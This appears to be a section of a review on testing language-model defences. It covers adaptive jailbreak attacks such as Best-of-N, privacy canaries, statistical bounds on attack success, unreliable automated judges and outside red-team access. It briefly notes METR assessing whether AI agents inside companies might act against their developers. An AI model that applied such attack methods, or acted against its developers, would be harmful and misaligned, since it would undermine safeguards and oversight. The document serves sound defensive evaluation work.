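Only 5 of the 20 defences of language-model behaviour that Zhou and colleagues reviewed had a full adaptive test, and 8 had none. Telling a full test from a partial one is partly a matter of judgement. When a second reviewer independently classified 30 of the 120 studies, agreement was lowest on this question, with a Cohen's κ of 0.71 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). A sample of that size would typically include about five of the 20 defences, so the exact split is uncertain.

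Adaptive testing by a defence's designers does not guarantee that it is robust either. The Circuit Breakers evaluation included adaptive attacks, but the attacks by Nasr and colleagues later succeeded against it every time.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows how much a static test can miss. The table gives how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded for each attacker.

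| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Automated attacker that can't see the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Automated attacker that adapts to the replies | 72 | 48 |

The defence stopped two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the static test, but only one third when the attacker could make ten attempts and adapt. Most of the additional successes didn't depend on the attacker seeing the replies, so varied attempts alone may reveal many weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses.

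### Privacy tests that hide the worst cases

Tests of privacy defences have similar faults, and another that is easier to overlook. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, note that designers usually report how many records an attacker can identify across a whole dataset. Suppose a system reveals that one person is in its training data but perfectly protects the other 24,999. The attacker identifies only 0.004% of the records, so the system looks excellent even though it gives that one person no privacy. Adding more well-protected people would improve the score without helping the person who was exposed.

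Testers can't attack every record thoroughly, so Aerni and colleagues add "canaries", artificial records that resemble the most vulnerable ones, and measure how reliably an attacker can identify the canaries. They tested five defences this way, adapting the attacks to each, and found about ten times as much leakage as the usual tests had shown.

The designers of these five defences had also compared them with weak competitors, differentially private models that were at most 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues trained such a model to at least 88% accuracy by using better techniques and so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. In their tests, it still protected the canaries better than any of the five defences. A new defence therefore needs to be compared with the best available alternative at similar accuracy.

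### What it means when no attack succeeds

Suppose 300 independent attack attempts all fail. If each had a probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate for this kind of attempt is below about 1%. For n attempts, the limit is roughly 3/n if n is large:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) |
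|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 420 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Real tests often fall in the top rows of this table. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), the most elaborate attacks succeeded in none of 30 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of more than 9%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases for static attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones, which made the adaptive test less precise even though it was the more important one. The adaptive sample was presumably smaller because adaptive attacks take much more computation.

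Small samples make it hard to compare defences too. If one defence lets through 4 of 40 attacks and another lets through 8, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The calculation also requires independent attempts. The attacker in *Composable Trust for Language Models* had ten attempts at each scenario, but the 300 attempts weren't independent, because a scenario that resists one attempt is likely to resist similar ones.

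More importantly, the limit applies only to the kind of attack tested. If all 300 attempts were known jailbreaks in English, the result doesn't show how the defence would handle other languages or new methods, and testing another 3,000 English jailbreaks wouldn't either. Attackers choose the methods most likely to work, so a tester usually learns more from trying a new kind of attack than from repeating an old one many times.

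### Why language models are harder to test

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and anyone can check this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that attacks on language models have no equally clear test. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without specialist knowledge can struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Some harmful answers don't reveal a weakness, for example if the user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it.

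Researchers usually let another language model judge the answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared such judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. A judge will therefore report

reported success rate = true success rate × recall / precision.

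A classifier trained to detect harmful answers had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If half of all answers were harmful and these figures still applied, the measured attack success rate would be 58% with the classifier and less than 4% with the chat model that had the lowest recall.

Gao recommends correcting reported rates for precision. This removes false successes but not missed ones, which are more dangerous for anyone deciding whether to trust a defence.

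The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave rates of 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Automatic judges do particularly badly on answers to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared common judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually difficult because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which left out most plain refusals. But the answers that a judge calls harmful determine the reported success rate. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

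Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. One common method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 harmless answers have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the results were corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand in their retest to guard against false successes.

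The judge's errors can also favour the defence. If the defence's filter resembles the judge, both will miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will get a nearly perfect score.

### Standard attacks and the danger of designing to the test

A standard set of attacks lets people compare defences under the same conditions, but designers can tune a defence to a published set. For this reason, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) show the details of the attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* only to authorised reviewers. They tested eight openly available models with 264 requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with 11 known jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

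Keeping a fixed set of attacks secret doesn't make it an adaptive test, because each attack is a single message that nobody changes after seeing the answer. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests or learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

The benchmark's judge is another source of uncertainty. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the full benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would have flagged more than the reported total of 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so the judge's error rate on the full benchmark is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as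 precise.

Standard attacks also go out of date. In *AgentDyn* (2026), even attacks the researchers designed by hand for each scenario succeeded in only 2.1% to 5.6% of cases against three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They concluded that attacks had fallen behind defences. A low success rate may therefore show only that the attacks are weak.

Zhou and colleagues found no public benchmark for testing defences against leaks between customers, providers that misreport what they serve, or attacks that drive up costs.

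### Can software do the testing?

An automated tester could make adaptive testing routine. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether an AI agent can read a paper on an image defence, study its code and produce images that defeat it. Software can check the result by counting the defended model's mistakes, so the benchmark needs no judge. It contains 51 defences from real research code and 24 that experts rewrote as exercises.

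The best agent on the exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. Another agent broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on the tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. These agents used models from early 2025 or before, so the results are no guide to what current models can do.

*Claudini* (March 2026) reports that AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A provider could use such agents to test each new version of its safeguards before release. However, designers could also tune their defences to the automated tester, as they did with earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat surviving automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that companies keep using human attackers.

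### What outside testers need from providers

Outside testers need a version of the service whose model and filters both stay the same during the study. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update models and the software around them without notice, so a later team can't tell whether a different result comes from a better attack or a different system.

Testers also need permission to attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful material often got accounts suspended. Suspensions can interrupt a study and also distort its results, because they remove the attempts that the provider notices and leave the rest. A written agreement can protect testers from suspension and legal action if they stay within its limits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, for instance, had OpenAI's permission to extract part of its models.

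Deep access lets testers design attacks for the actual defence instead of guessing how it works. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence in the system. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, to assess the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR was not assessing the companies' defences against attackers, but a test of those defences would need similar access.

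OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early versions of its models, which began with GPT-4. Early testing gives the company time to fix problems, but testers need to repeat the important attacks on the final version because the model and its safeguards may have changed.

Freedom to publish matters because companies have an interest in how the results look. They also have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as a working attack that they haven't yet blocked. METR's report therefore states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a risk report by Anthropic, the reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried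 to mark each conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence, so that readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.
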